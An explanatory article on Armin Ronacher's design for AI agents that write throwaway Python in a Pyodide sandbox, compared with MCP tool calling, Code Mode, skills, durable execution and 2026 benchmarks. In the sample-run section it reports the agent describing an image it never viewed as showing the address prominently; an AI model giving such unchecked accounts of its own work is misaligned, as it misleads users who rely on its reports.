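# Armin Ronacher's "Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code" and agents that write code instead of calling tools

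## Agents, tools and Ronacher's case against MCP

Armin Ronacher's *Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code* (October 2025) is a short blog post about AI agents that write programs to do work unrelated to programming. Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, proposes that such an agent should write a small Python program for the task, run it in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can access) and then discard it. He had been trying this at his company, Earendil. The post contains no measurements. Most of its reasoning comes from his posts of July and August 2025, in which he objected to the usual way of equipping agents with tools, and in particular to the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

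### What a tool call involves

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, the program around the model (called the harness) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then produces the next step. Running the model is called inference, and it takes time and costs money at every step.

A model by itself only produces text, so developers give it tools. A tool is a predefined function in the harness or on a server, and the model's input includes the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. *Code Mode* (2025), a post by Kenton Varda and Sunil Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, explains the mechanics using a weather service as an example. The model learns in training to emit a special marker, with no equivalent in ordinary text, before a tool call. It then writes a short message in JSON, a standard format for structured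 data, with the function's name and arguments (such as Austin, Texas), and ends with a closing marker. The harness pauses the model, runs the function and puts the result into the model's input between further markers, and then the model continues.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tool descriptions take up room before the model has read the user's request, and every tool result takes up more.

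Anthropic launched MCP, an open standard for supplying tools to agents, in November 2024. Anthropic says that before MCP, connecting an agent to an outside system usually required a custom integration for each pairing. With MCP, someone writes a server for the system once. The server publishes a list of tools with their descriptions, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a record in Salesforce, a customer database. The model calls the Drive tool, which puts the whole transcript in the context window. To attach it, the model has to write out the entire text as an argument to the Salesforce tool. The transcript therefore goes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A longer document might not fit in the context window,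 and the model may make mistakes when copying so much text. An ordinary program can do the same job in two lines, by fetching the file into a variable and passing that variable to the next function, without a model having to read the transcript.

### The objections of July 2025

In *Tools*, a July post, Ronacher (2025) found two major flaws in MCP. An agent can combine MCP tools only through inference, because the model has to pass the data from one tool to the next. MCP also uses too much context, first for the tool descriptions and then for each call. Ronacher held that writing and running code uses less.

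The complaints overlap in the case of the transcript, which uses so much context because the model has to copy it. But Anthropic estimates that an agent with access to thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reaches the user's request, even if it then makes only one call. A fix for the copying does not automatically reduce the context that descriptions use.

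As evidence, Ronacher invited readers to do a task on GitHub, the code-hosting site, through the GitHub MCP server and then repeat it with gh, GitHub's command-line program. He thought gh would almost certainly use far less context and be quicker. He published no figures and specified neither a task nor a model, so this is an informal observation by an experienced user. GitHub is also about the most favorable example for the command line that anyone could pick. Richardson, vice-president of engineering at the software company Posit, explained why in a 2026 talk that Posit put online. Models can already use gh because it was in their training data, whereas the GitHub server offers many dozens of tools whose descriptions all load at the start. If a command-line program wasn't in the training data, somebody has to explain it or the agent has to read its help pages, which also uses tokens.

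People had already objected to Ronacher that code might suit programmers while MCP suits everyone else, such as somebody automating a task at a financial company, or that future models might handle far more tools. He answered that every proposal for larger toolsets added a step in which a model picks out the relevant tools, and so still relied on inference. He thought generated code was the better choice for people who don't program too, because pieces of code can be combined in any field. He applied that belief in the October post.

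Ronacher allowed a partial exception for Playwright, which is software for controlling a web browser. An agent that visits an unfamiliar page has to read it and choose what to click, so inference is hard to avoid at any step. But when developers test their own site, the agent can learn the pages from the code, write a Playwright script and run it straight through. Ronacher also qualified his verdict on MCP, saying that it felt too much like a dead end "in the current form". He wished he could embed an MCP client in a shell script, so that generated code could call remote MCP services, but he thought this incredibly hard because nobody had written the tools with that kind of automation in mind. Within three months Cloudflare had built something close to what he wanted.

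### One tool that runs Python

Before that, Ronacher had second thoughts about the command line, and his August post, *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (Ronacher, 2025), explains why. Command-line programs differ between platforms and versions, some lack documentation, and his agents routinely failed the first time they used them. Anthropic's models sometimes had trouble passing line breaks or control characters through the shell. Programs that had their own syntax and weren't in the training data could be very frustrating. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also used a smaller model to check shell commands for danger before running them, which slowed down any task that needed several turns.

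Ronacher's agents had particular trouble managing sessions. To find a bug with the LLDB debugger, an agent has to keep the debugger open and send it one command after another. His agents could do this through tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive, but in some tests the agent renamed the session halfway through, then lost track of it and left it running.

MCP servers, however, could hold a session open without extra effort by the agent. So Ronacher suggested an MCP server whose only tool is a Python interpreter that runs whatever code the model sends and remembers its variables between calls. His public version, pexpect-mcp, comes with pexpect, an old and stable library for controlling interactive programs. The library's central class has 36 functions. A conventional server might turn many of them into separate tools, and even the most basic use (start a file copy, wait for the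 password prompt, send the password) would then take three calls with inference in between. With pexpect-mcp, the model sends all three lines together. The tool's description is a short paragraph with one example. Because the model sends ordinary Python, it can also save the session afterwards as a script that a person can run without MCP, and Ronacher timed one such replay.

Ronacher had started with a less successful experiment on Playwright, whose MCP server defines about 30 tools. His replacement, playwrightess, defines one, which runs JavaScript against the Playwright library. An agent that needs data from several pages can loop over them in a single program, with no inference between pages, and collect the results in a variable. But Ronacher conceded that playwrightess did not perform better than Playwright's own server as it stood. The model's scripts were wordy, and he had not tuned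 the balance between screenshots and extracted text.

Cutting 30 descriptions to one also means that the model needs another source for the knowledge in the other 29. For pexpect and Playwright, that source is its training. Ronacher admitted that the method works less well with code the model has never seen, though the model still knows Python and can explore the code using built-in functions that list what is available.

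### Letting code call MCP

Varda and Pai reached a similar diagnosis in September 2025 but built on the protocol instead of bypassing it. They argued that models have learned from real code in millions of open-source projects, while the tool calls in their training are few and contrived. A model should therefore do better at writing a program that calls MCP than at calling MCP directly. They reported that this approach let agents handle many more tools, and more complex ones, but gave no numbers.

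Their design is called Code Mode, a name since used for similar systems elsewhere. Cloudflare's software fetches an MCP server's list of tools and converts it into a programming interface in TypeScript (a form of JavaScript with type declarations), with the tool descriptions as comments. The agent gets a single tool, which runs TypeScript. Its program runs in a sandbox without internet access and can reach the outside only through functions that stand for the MCP tools. When the program calls one of these functions, the harness forwards the call to the right server. Only what the program prints goes back to the model, so the program could copy the meeting transcript from Drive to Salesforce without the transcript entering the context window.

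The first version did less to reduce the space taken up by tool descriptions, because it still loaded the whole generated interface into the context. Anthropic addressed this problem in a November 2025 post about code execution with MCP. In its approach, each tool becomes a file in a tree of folders, and the agent lists the folders and opens only the files it needs. Anthropic says this reduces consumption for the Drive and Salesforce task from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". The figure comes from a worked example rather than a benchmark, and Anthropic doesn't report how often an agent completed the task correctly. The percentage measures only the reduction in tokens, while time and money also depend on running the sandbox and on the code the model writes. Anthropic also warns that secure execution, resource limits and monitoring add overhead that direct tool calls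 avoid. In *Code Mode*, a conference talk, Pai (2026) later presented a Cloudflare version that lets the model search a large interface instead of loading it all at once.

Varda and Pai argue that MCP is still useful when agents write code, because it is uniform. They acknowledge that almost every MCP server merely wraps an interface that already existed, but conventional interfaces each handle connection, documentation and authorization a little differently. MCP standardizes how to connect, where to find the documentation and how authorization works, so an agent can use a server even when the agent's developer and the server's developer have never heard of each other. In the October post, Ronacher called Cloudflare's approach quite interesting and to some degree probably the right place to end up, though his own agent, which he describes there, gets outside data mainly through files.

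Authorization seems to be the strongest part of this answer. Richardson wanted Claude Code to read customer-support tickets in Zendesk, a help-desk service, and work out what had gone wrong. Zendesk requires a login, and Richardson did not want a password or key anywhere in the agent's context. With an MCP server, the server holds the key and the agent sees only the tools. Richardson could also choose which tools to include, and left out Zendesk's command for deleting tickets in bulk. Because MCP has a standard login procedure, colleagues who never open a terminal can connect with just a web address. Posit sells a platform that hosts MCP servers, so the company has a stake in the argument, but Richardson's advice is not one-sided. Some of the agents Richardson has deployed are explicitly told to use gh instead of the GitHub server.

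Sean Lynch went further, suggesting that the ideal MCP might be only an authentication gateway, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in June. In *Comment*, Willison (2026) wrote that an agent running in a terminal with unrestricted internet access has almost no reason to use MCP, because it can call services directly. Developers building something more cautious will want to control which services it reaches, hide the keys, let users connect their accounts and keep a log, and MCP makes all of this easier. Ronacher had formed his view mostly on coding agents, which are the first kind.

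### Skills, and a change of mind

By December 2025 Ronacher was moving all his MCP servers to skills. *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts* (Ronacher, 2025) describes a skill as a short summary in the agent's context that points to a file of instructions for using ordinary tools. A skill adds no tool definition. The agent keeps the shell and its other tools, reads the instructions when it needs them, and combines commands as it learned to in training.

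His last few servers tend to support the authentication argument. He had added one for Linear, an issue tracker, and one for Sentry, which collects software error reports, mostly because of authentication problems and because neither service had a great command-line program. He thought the Sentry server was probably among the better designed, but it still took up around 8,000 tokens as soon as he loaded it.

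Ronacher rejected two ways to avoid loading every tool description at the start. With Anthropic's deferred loading, developers declare every tool up front, but a tool's description enters the conversation only after a search finds it. In his experience, skills still worked better and didn't need the extra engineering, though he offered no measurements. Peter Steinberger's program mcporter turns MCP tools into shell commands, but the model then has no information about which commands exist, so somebody has to write a summary for it.

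Such summaries go out of date because the developers of MCP servers change their tool descriptions whenever they like. At one point the Sentry server switched its query syntax to natural language. This was a great improvement for an agent that reads the description afresh, but Ronacher's notes on the old syntax became a hindrance, and he did not notice straight away. Steve Krouse had made the opposite case a month earlier, in remarks that Willison (2025) reposted. Krouse argued that an ordinary interface is a promise to developers whose code depends on it, whereas a model reads an MCP server's specification every time, so the server can change constantly without breaking anything.

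Both can be right. Krouse's freedom lasts only as long as the model rereads the descriptions every time, which is the overhead Ronacher wants to avoid. Anyone who saves a script or a page of notes needs stability again. Throwaway code should have less of this problem if the agent writes it against the current description, because nothing is saved that could go out of date.

Ronacher's solution was to have Claude write and maintain a Sentry skill. He admitted that the skill was "probably quite buggy" and needed updating, but he found that it worked out better because the tool was largely under his control and he could ask the agent to adjust it whenever it broke. This is one programmer's account of what was convenient for him, and he said that all of it would quite likely change.

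It did, within a year. In January, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Pi* that he almost exclusively used a small coding agent of that name, and Pi's website used to advertise the agent's lack of MCP support. In September, Earendil's *You Said No MCP!* (2026) announced that Pi now supports MCP. Two days later, Earendil's *Pi 1.0* (2026) listed MCP support among the new features of the first full release.

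Pi reaches MCP through its own code mode, in which the agent writes JavaScript and the MCP tools appear as functions. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the shell no longer sufficed because it can combine only programs, and some of what an agent does is not a program. To show the model an image, for example, the harness itself has to insert the picture into the model's input. Pi's JavaScript therefore runs on the harness side, in a sandbox with no network and no file system, where it can only call tools. In a demonstration by Earendil, one such program listed the 167 open issues in Pi's tracker through the MCP server for Linear, which Ronacher had given up the year before. It then fetched the comments on each issue and had a classifying model rate their tone. The program made 335 calls in total and returned only a brief tally and a list of titles to the agent.

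Ronacher's view of MCP changed less than the announcement's title suggests. Earendil still calls MCP hard to compose, but now mainly blames the servers, many of which return text for a model to read instead of the structured data a program would need. Ronacher said something very similar in July 2025, when he wished for an MCP client inside a shell script.

MCP has also changed, in one respect moving away from Ronacher's August 2025 proposal. He had praised its session management, but Adam Johnson (2026) explains in *Django* that the version of 28 July 2026 is stateless by default, with no opening handshake or session ID. A server like pexpect-mcp can still keep variables in memory, but if several clients share it, it now needs its own way to distinguish their sessions. Pi's code mode avoids this problem by storing its state in the conversation transcript.

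Claude Code, which Ronacher had used for his 2025 debugging experiment, got an experimental code mode in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026), the agent can now write JavaScript that chains, filters and parallelizes calls to its built-in tools, which run shell commands and read and edit files without depending on MCP.

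## How the throwaway-code agent works

The agent in the October 2025 post does nearly all its work through one tool, which runs Python. Ronacher had proposed much the same tool in August, as an MCP server for debugging. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it in the sandbox and returns whatever it printed. The model then writes another program or finishes. Most of the post is about what this loop requires: an interpreter the harness can stop, files the harness controls, and a way to resume a long task after a crash.

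### Pyodide

Pyodide is an open-source project that compiles the standard Python interpreter to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that runs in browsers and in Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript on a server. A developer whose harness already runs in Node can install Pyodide like any other package. Several startups host it as a service, but Ronacher thinks it is easy enough for developers to run on their own machines. The later discussion of risks covers how well Pyodide confines hostile code.

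Ronacher chose it largely because Python has well-established libraries for editing PDFs and Word documents, drawing images and much else. Models' training already covers these libraries, so, as with pexpect in August, nobody has to describe them in the context window.

The library does have to be installable, though. Pyodide's installer, micropip, can fetch packages from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to Pyodide's *Loading packages*, micropip accepts packages written purely in Python and compiled packages built for WebAssembly. Many popular libraries contain C, C++ or Rust, and installation fails if nobody has built them for WebAssembly, as explained in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of PyScript, a project that runs Python in web pages.

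When Ronacher wrote his post, Pyodide's maintainers had to do this work themselves, and they built and hosted more than 300 packages. In 2026 the Python community accepted *PEP 783*, a packaging standard that lets a library's own developers upload WebAssembly builds to PyPI. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, counted 28 packages with such builds by June. Common libraries are therefore likely to work, but a less common one may not install, even if the model can write code that uses it.

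Ronacher recommends running Pyodide in a web worker, a separate JavaScript thread. A generated program may contain an endless loop, which would block the harness from stopping it if both ran on the same thread. WebAssembly has no built-in way to interrupt running code, even from another thread. Pyodide's *Interrupting execution* describes a workaround in which the two threads share one byte of memory. When time is up, the harness sets the byte to 2, the number Unix systems use for Ctrl-C. The interpreter detects the 2, raises Python's KeyboardInterrupt error and resets the byte to 0. Compiled C code inside a library stops only if it makes the same check. If it doesn't, the harness can shut down the whole worker, but this loses whatever the interpreter had in memory.

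### Files as the only way out

A program in the sandbox has no network access, so it can't download a customer record or post a result. It can open files, and Ronacher uses files to connect the program to the outside.

Pyodide's files normally exist only in memory, and its *Dealing with the file system* shows that the JavaScript outside can read and write them. A harness can therefore put a spreadsheet into a folder before the program starts and collect a chart afterwards. Ronacher also intercepts file operations, so some folders don't need stored files. For example, if a program opens `/customers/1042.json`, the harness can recognize the path, request that record from the company's server, and return the response as the file's contents. The program can reach only what the developer has mapped to a path. The harness can also add the login key to the request, so the key never has to appear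 in the program or the model's context.

The developer can permit reading and writing separately. Customer records might be read-only while an output folder accepts new files.

Ronacher prefers files to special functions because models have extensive knowledge of how files work. A new data source then needs a path instead of a tool with its own description and arguments. The model still has to find the path by listing folders or get it from its instructions. In Ronacher's sample run, described below, the model opens `/network/current-ip` straight away although the user never mentioned it, so the harness had presumably given it the location.

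### Making a file read wait for the network

Reading a file in Python is synchronous, so the program waits at that line until it has the data. But a network request in JavaScript is asynchronous. It returns immediately, and the response arrives later, once the thread is free to receive it. If the thread blocked until its own request finished, it would wait forever, because a blocked thread can't receive the response.

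Ronacher's solution is to hand the request to a second worker. In his simplified code, it goes like this:

1. The thread that needs the file sets aside four bytes of memory that both threads can see, containing the number 0. It also opens a message channel.
2. It sends the second worker the address to fetch, the shared memory and one end of the channel.
3. It calls `Atomics.wait`, which suspends the thread if the number is still 0.
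4. The second worker fetches the address in the ordinary asynchronous way. It puts the data into the channel, changes the number to 1 and calls `Atomics.notify`. If the request failed, it sends the error and changes the number to −1.
5. The first thread wakes up, takes the message from its end of the channel, and either returns the data as the file's contents or raises an error.

To the Python program, this looks like a slow disk.

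The number is there because the second worker might finish before the first thread starts waiting, and the thread would then miss the wake-up signal and keep waiting. *Atomics.wait, Atomics.notify, Atomics.waitAsync*, from the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node, explains that `Atomics.wait` returns at once if the number has already changed. A suspended worker also uses no processor time, according to PyScript. Browsers don't allow this kind of waiting on a page's main thread, which is another reason to keep Pyodide in a worker.

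Ronacher's simplified code sets no limit on the wait. If the remote server never responds, the Python program hangs, and it can't check for the 2 that is supposed to interrupt it because its thread is suspended. An example from Pyodide would deal with this by waiting 50 milliseconds at a time and checking for an interrupt in between.

Ronacher would have preferred to do without the second worker. Pyodide can already pause a Python program during an asynchronous call and continue it afterwards, a technique called stack switching, but in October 2025 this did not work for Emscripten's file interface. (Emscripten is the toolkit that compiles Pyodide and supplies its file system.)

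### Resuming after a crash

An agent may work for a long time, and its process may die before it finishes. Starting again means paying for all the inference a second time. Durable execution avoids this by saving progress along the way, and Ronacher's version needs little more than a loop and somewhere to store data. In Python, the idea looks roughly like this:

```python
for step in range(1, MAX_STEPS + 1):
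    key = f"{task}:{step}"
    saved = load(key)
    if saved is None:
        state = run_step(state)   # one model turn and the code it asks for
        save(key, state)
    else:
        state = saved
    if finished(state):
        break
```

The state is the conversation so far, plus anything else the agent will need, such as the files it has created.

Suppose task 17 is to send a manager a sales chart. In step 1 the agent reads the sales data, in step 2 it writes regional totals to a file, in step 3 it draws the chart, and in step 4 it emails the result. The server loses power just after step 2. When the task restarts, the loop begins at the top, but it finds saved states under `17:1` and `17:2` and loads them without running the model. It finds nothing under `17:3`, so it runs step 3 and continues. This works only if the saved state includes the file of totals, because the new Pyodide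 process starts with an empty file system.

Suppose the power fails during step 4, after the mail server has accepted the message but before the loop has saved its state. On restart there is no saved state under `17:4`, so the agent runs the step again and the manager gets two emails. They may not match, because the model writes the second one from scratch.

Ronacher's own agent is exposed to this. His November follow-up, *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (Ronacher, 2025), explains that the agent doesn't chat with its user. Instead of showing the user its intermediate messages, it reports by email through an output tool.

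Distributed systems have long had this problem. useworkflow.dev's *Idempotency* gives the example of a payment service that charges somebody $10, but a network failure loses the confirmation, so the caller assumes the charge failed and repeats it. Many payment services therefore accept an idempotency key, a unique label for the operation, and ignore a second request with the same label. AWS advises developers to generate the key once and reuse it for every attempt. With throwaway code, it seems safer for the harness to supply the key than the model, which might write a different program on the second attempt and invent a new key. The harness could use the task and step numbers, which stay the same between attempts, provided the step makes only one such request. For services that don't accept keys, teaching slides from UT Austin suggest embedding a searchable marker in whatever the program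 creates. Before opening a pull request (a proposed change to a code project), for example, the program can check whether one with that marker already exists.

### Absurd

In October, Ronacher was disappointed that no really simple durable execution system ran on an ordinary database. By November he had built one, Absurd, which he introduced in *Absurd Workflows* (Ronacher, 2025). It needs only Postgres and a thin client library, and its core is a single SQL file.

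In Absurd, a program puts a task in a queue, and a worker process picks it up and runs its steps. Absurd stores each step's result as a checkpoint. An agent decides what to do as it goes, unlike an ordinary workflow with steps planned in advance, so Ronacher treats it as one step that repeats. Absurd numbers the repetitions automatically, and each checkpoint holds only the new messages from that repetition, which takes less space than saving the whole conversation every time. A task can also sleep for a week or wait for an event, such as a user confirming an email address.

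Ronacher's announcement described durable execution as surviving crashes "without losing state or duplicating work", but only finished steps are protected from duplication. According to *Concepts*, in Absurd's documentation, a step never runs again once it has completed and Absurd has stored its result. If a step sends an email and the process dies before the result is stored, the retry sends the email again. Code outside any step may also run several times. Each worker holds a task on a time-limited lease, and if a slow worker's lease runs out, a second worker can start the same task while the first is still running it. According to the documentation, developers should design their steps to tolerate this. Absurd's idempotency keys prevent the same task from entering the queue twice, but they don't prevent a repeated step from sending a second email.

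Smaller steps narrow the gap. In Ronacher's November example, one step contains both the model's turn and the resulting tool calls. *How durability works*, the documentation for an add-on to Absurd, describes saving every model response and every tool call separately. If the process dies during a tool call, the retry then repeats the same call instead of getting a new response from the model. The documentation claims that a tool with a side effect therefore runs exactly once, which is too strong because the process can still die between the effect and the save.

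A resumed task may also load a state that no longer makes sense, perhaps because a file it depends on is damaged. Ronacher handles this by adding a message to the conversation suggesting that the model go back a few steps and redo one of them.

By April 2026, Earendil had used Absurd in production for about five months. Ronacher reported in *Absurd In Production* that the basic design had held up, and that most changes dealt with problems that appear only under real workloads, such as deadlocks and broken workers. One addition lets a program check whether a step already has a saved result before deciding what to do next, but this check can't show whether an email went out before a crash. Earendil uses Absurd mainly for agents, but also for scheduled jobs and background work that has to survive software updates.

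Ronacher is especially pleased with how small it has stayed. Its Python client library has about 1,900 lines, while the one for Temporal, an established competitor, has roughly 170,000. He also lists missing features, including a built-in scheduler, a way for incoming web requests to wake a task, and an efficient way to delete old data. All of this is the developer's own account, and he gives no figures for how many tasks crashed, resumed correctly or did something twice.

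### Describe and Help

Code can't do everything in these tasks, so Ronacher suggests two simple tools besides the interpreter.

`Describe` runs a model on a file. Ronacher's example is a zip archive, which the agent can unpack with a few lines of Python. If the archive contains a photograph, Python can report its dimensions or turn it gray, but describing what it shows requires model inference.

For this to work, both tools need access to the same files. Ronacher describes a dead end as, for example, a tool that generates an image but can pass it to only one other tool, so the agent can't put the image into a zip archive. In his agent, `Describe` and similar tools accept a path in the virtual file system. The interpreter can unpack 50 photographs, a model can describe them, and another program can sort them using the descriptions. In November 2025, he was using Gemini 2.5 to extract information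 from images, partly because Anthropic's Sonnet models tended to trigger a safety filter.

`Help` answers how-to questions, such as which Python code would make a chart from a given Excel file. It may use a model to search a collection of documents, or the developer can skip the tool and leave instructions in text files for the agent to read. These files resemble the skills Ronacher adopted for his coding agents two months later.

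### The sample run

Ronacher had an AI write a small demonstration called mini-agent, which he published with the log of one run. The task in that run was to find the current IP address (the number that identifies a computer on a network) and make a picture of it. He called it "Pretty pointless, but a lot of fun!"

In step 1, the model wrote a three-line program that opened `/network/current-ip` and printed its contents. Opening that file triggered a network request through the mechanism above. The program printed 255.255.255.255, which can't be any one computer's address because networks reserve it for messages to every machine at once. Ronacher may have masked the real address before publishing the log. Either way, the run isn't evidence that the agent gets correct answers.

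In step 2, the model wrote a much longer program using matplotlib, a Python charting library. Pyodide loaded matplotlib and 11 other packages, but the program crashed because matplotlib tried to display the chart in a web page and there was none. A programmer who knew matplotlib well could have fixed this with one line that made it write only to a file. Instead, the model started over in step 3 with Pillow, a simpler image library, and the new program saved a picture to the output folder. In step 4, the model signaled that it had finished, and the harness copied the picture out of the sandbox.

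The agent recovered without help, using only the error message. But that message was about 40 lines long and stayed in the conversation for the rest of the run. In a longer task, such messages would accumulate. Ronacher later suggested giving error-prone work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, which reports back only the result and perhaps a short note on what didn't work.

The harness saved the state after every step, including the failed one. Durable execution treats a crash as a completed step's result, so an agent resuming after step 2 would load the error message and go on to Pillow. Resuming after step 1 would have been riskier, because the step 2 program uses the variable `ip_address` without defining it and relies on the interpreter still having it from step 1. After a restart, the conversation would still show the variable, but a new interpreter wouldn't have it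 unless the harness had saved the variable too.

The model's closing message described the picture as displaying the address prominently in the center, but the model had never viewed the picture. The program tried to load a large font from a typical Linux location and, if the font wasn't there, fell back on Pillow's tiny default. The log doesn't record which font it used. The agent could have checked the picture with `Describe`, but it used only its Python tool in this run.

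## Is code more reliable and flexible than tool calls?

Ronacher expected code to work better than long lists of tools for four reasons. Models write code better than they make tool calls, because their training contains far more code than tool calls. A person can review the method in a program more easily than hundreds of results. A saved program can run again without inference. And one interpreter can handle tasks that nobody has written a tool for.

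Ronacher backed these claims with arguments and his own experience. Several research groups ran controlled comparisons in 2026, but none tested the agent from his October post. Most offered a model the same functions in two ways, as tools and as functions a program could call. The October agent has few special functions and works mainly with files and well-known Python libraries, so the studies are better tests of his reasons than of his design.

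### Writing code and writing tool calls

Varda and Pai make the same argument about training, comparing a model making tool calls to Shakespeare writing a play in Mandarin after a month of lessons. If they are right, a model should fill in a function's arguments more accurately in Python than in JSON, even when the program only has to call that function.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared JSON tool calls with Python scripts on 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. They tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each model answered once in each format. The functions just returned their arguments, so the score measured only how well the model wrote the calls.

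Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The gains ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.8 to 10.6 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, and most were small enough to be due to chance. The other three models did 20 to 27 points worse with code, which made the average over all 14 slightly lower for code (77.0%) than for JSON (78.6%).

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini all failed because they wrote a backslash and the letter n where a line break belonged, which crashed any script longer than one line. The scripts had to pass through a shell command, where Ronacher had also seen Anthropic's models struggle with line breaks in 2025. A model can apparently know Python well and still fail to pass a working script through the shell. Patel and colleagues think newer generations have mostly overcome this problem, but GPT-5.4-mini, which dates from March 2026, still has it, while the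 older GPT-5-nano doesn't.

So recent models are usually at least as accurate in Python, and sometimes clearly better. This study didn't test whether that's because they have seen more code, which would require training models on different amounts of code and tool calls.

Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many separate calls. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably made up to 70 JSON calls at once, began to leave some out at 72, and never produced the full set at 100. With a script, it made all 100. But GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in JSON, so this is not a general limit of the format.

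Patel and colleagues also tried chains, in which one function's result feeds the next. Code did better for six models and JSON for seven, with one tie, although code was well ahead on chains of 12 or more calls. But the test's functions only return their arguments, so they can't supply a real intermediate result. When the task was to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square, the model's script called the circumference function, then calculated the value itself and passed that on. This wouldn't work for a value that can't be calculated, such as a customer's account number. The test therefore leaves out what Ronacher wanted from code, which was to pass data from one tool to another without inference.

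### Code mode on whole tasks

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) did include it. Rai built a simulated company with 42 working tools on 12 MCP servers, for billing, support, HR and so on. The 119 tasks came from 21 templates, such as following a chain of lookups or adding up invoices. Rai scored them by checking the company's state afterwards. Three open-weight models (models anyone can download) did each task both with plain MCP, which loaded every tool description, and with code mode, in which they searched for functions and could run up to three programs.

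| Model | Success with plain MCP | Success with code mode | Reduction in tokens with code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

Gemma's gain in success is not statistically significant. The other two are, and all three models used far fewer tokens.

In code mode, though, the models wrote programs and also no longer had all 42 tool descriptions in their context. Rai separated these two changes by keeping JSON calls but having a small model pick out a few relevant tools first, the kind of filtering Ronacher had criticized in July 2025. The filter alone raised Nemotron's score to 56.3%, about as high as code mode did, so the shorter context may explain most of its improvement. The filter didn't improve Qwen's score (82.4%), but code mode improved it a lot, so writing programs seems to help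 Qwen.

Code mode had a clearer advantage when the list of tools was longer. Rai padded the catalog to 2,000 tools and gave Qwen ten tasks. Plain MCP failed all ten because the tool descriptions no longer fit into the context window, while code mode solved nine. The test is small, but it supports Ronacher's complaint about context.

### Functions the model has never seen

In the results above, each function came with a note that Rai had written by hand to describe what it returns. When Rai removed the notes and ran code mode again, Qwen barely changed, at 97.5%, but Gemma fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron from 55.5% to 16.0%. Gemma and Nemotron both did considerably worse than with plain MCP.

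A likely reason is that the model has to write code for handling a result before it receives that result. Suppose a function looks up customers by name. With an ordinary tool call, the model reads the result and then chooses the next step. If it writes a program instead, the code must already match what the function returns, including whether that is one record or a list and whether the field it needs is called `id` or `customer_id`, and a wrong guess may crash the program.

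Ronacher admitted in August 2025 that his method works "not quite as well" when the model doesn't know the code it has to use. Two of Rai's three models did much worse than that suggests. The problem is also realistic. In Varda and Pai's published example, the generated TypeScript's return types allow any field with any value, which gives the model no more help than Rai's version without notes.

The model can work around this by printing a result, reading it and then writing the rest of the program. Rai's models had little chance to do this because they got only three programs per task and their step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

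The October agent should be less affected, because models have already learned what Pillow or a spreadsheet library returns. But when the harness fills a file from a company's own server, the model can open the file but has to read it to find out which fields it contains.

### Reviewing the method instead of the results

Ronacher argues in his July post that code is easier for people to check, and gives arithmetic as the simplest case. Checking a calculation that a model did by inference can take almost as long as doing the calculation, but if the model writes a Python formula, a person can review the formula and rely on Python to apply it correctly to every row. None of the studies measured whether people find code easier to check.

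His main example was converting his blog from the text format reStructuredText to Markdown, which he had put off for a long time. He didn't trust a model to rewrite hundreds of posts, because it might run out of context and start inventing text or slightly changing his wording, and he might not notice.

So he had the model write programs to do it. The first parsed each old post into a syntax tree (a structured representation of its headings, links and paragraphs), converted this into a Markdown tree, and produced a web page from it. A second script compared the new page with the old one. Some differences were harmless, such as footnotes that the two formats' libraries display differently, and Ronacher told the model to work out which to ignore. A third script analyzed the remaining differences across hundreds of files so the model could fix the converter and try again.

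He started with 10 posts, waited until the differences were small, and then ran the loop on all of them. After about 30 minutes he found the result "pretty acceptable". He spot-checked the results and asked another model to review the code. He said there were at worst small errors in the Markdown, and the text would not have been corrupted. He also noted that inference cost about the same for 15 posts as for 150, since the model only had to read the differences that the scripts hadn't dismissed.

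This is a good way to convert a blog, and it's hard to imagine getting the same confidence from a model that retyped every post. But much of that confidence came from the old web pages, which gave Ronacher a correct answer to compare each new page with. Somebody who asks an agent for a new sales analysis has no old version to check it against. The scripts were also not fully independent, because the same model wrote the converter and decided which differences to ignore, so one misunderstanding could affect both. His spot checks and the second model were meant to reduce that risk, but he published no count of errors.

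Ronacher can read a converter and judge whether it makes sense, but he also wanted code to serve people who don't program. He suggested that a model could explain to them in plain language what a script does. They would then be relying on the explanation. It's quite possible that nobody will read throwaway code at all. The harness can keep a copy in its log, so somebody can at least find out later how the agent got a number.

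### Running the same program again

In August, Ronacher gave Claude a small C program that crashed and asked it to find the cause with the LLDB debugger, through the pexpect-mcp server described earlier. Claude ran the program in the debugger, read the source, inspected some variables and found that the program was writing to an array that didn't exist. By Ronacher's count, this took about 45 seconds and 7 tool calls. He then had Claude save its commands as a script. In a fresh session, the script reproduced the diagnosis with one tool call in less than 5 seconds.

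These numbers are rough. The log he published contains 14 calls to the Python tool, so perhaps he timed a different run. One call failed because the model misused pexpect, and another timed out after waiting 15 seconds for the debugger to close. A second attempt would probably have been faster even if the model had written everything from scratch.

The model wrote Python in both of Ronacher's sessions, so he wasn't comparing code with ordinary tool calls. The second session was fast because he had kept the program, whereas the October agent throws its programs away. That agent can still save inference within one task, because a single loop can process 300 files. But if the user asks for the same report next month, the agent has to write a new program, which may work differently.

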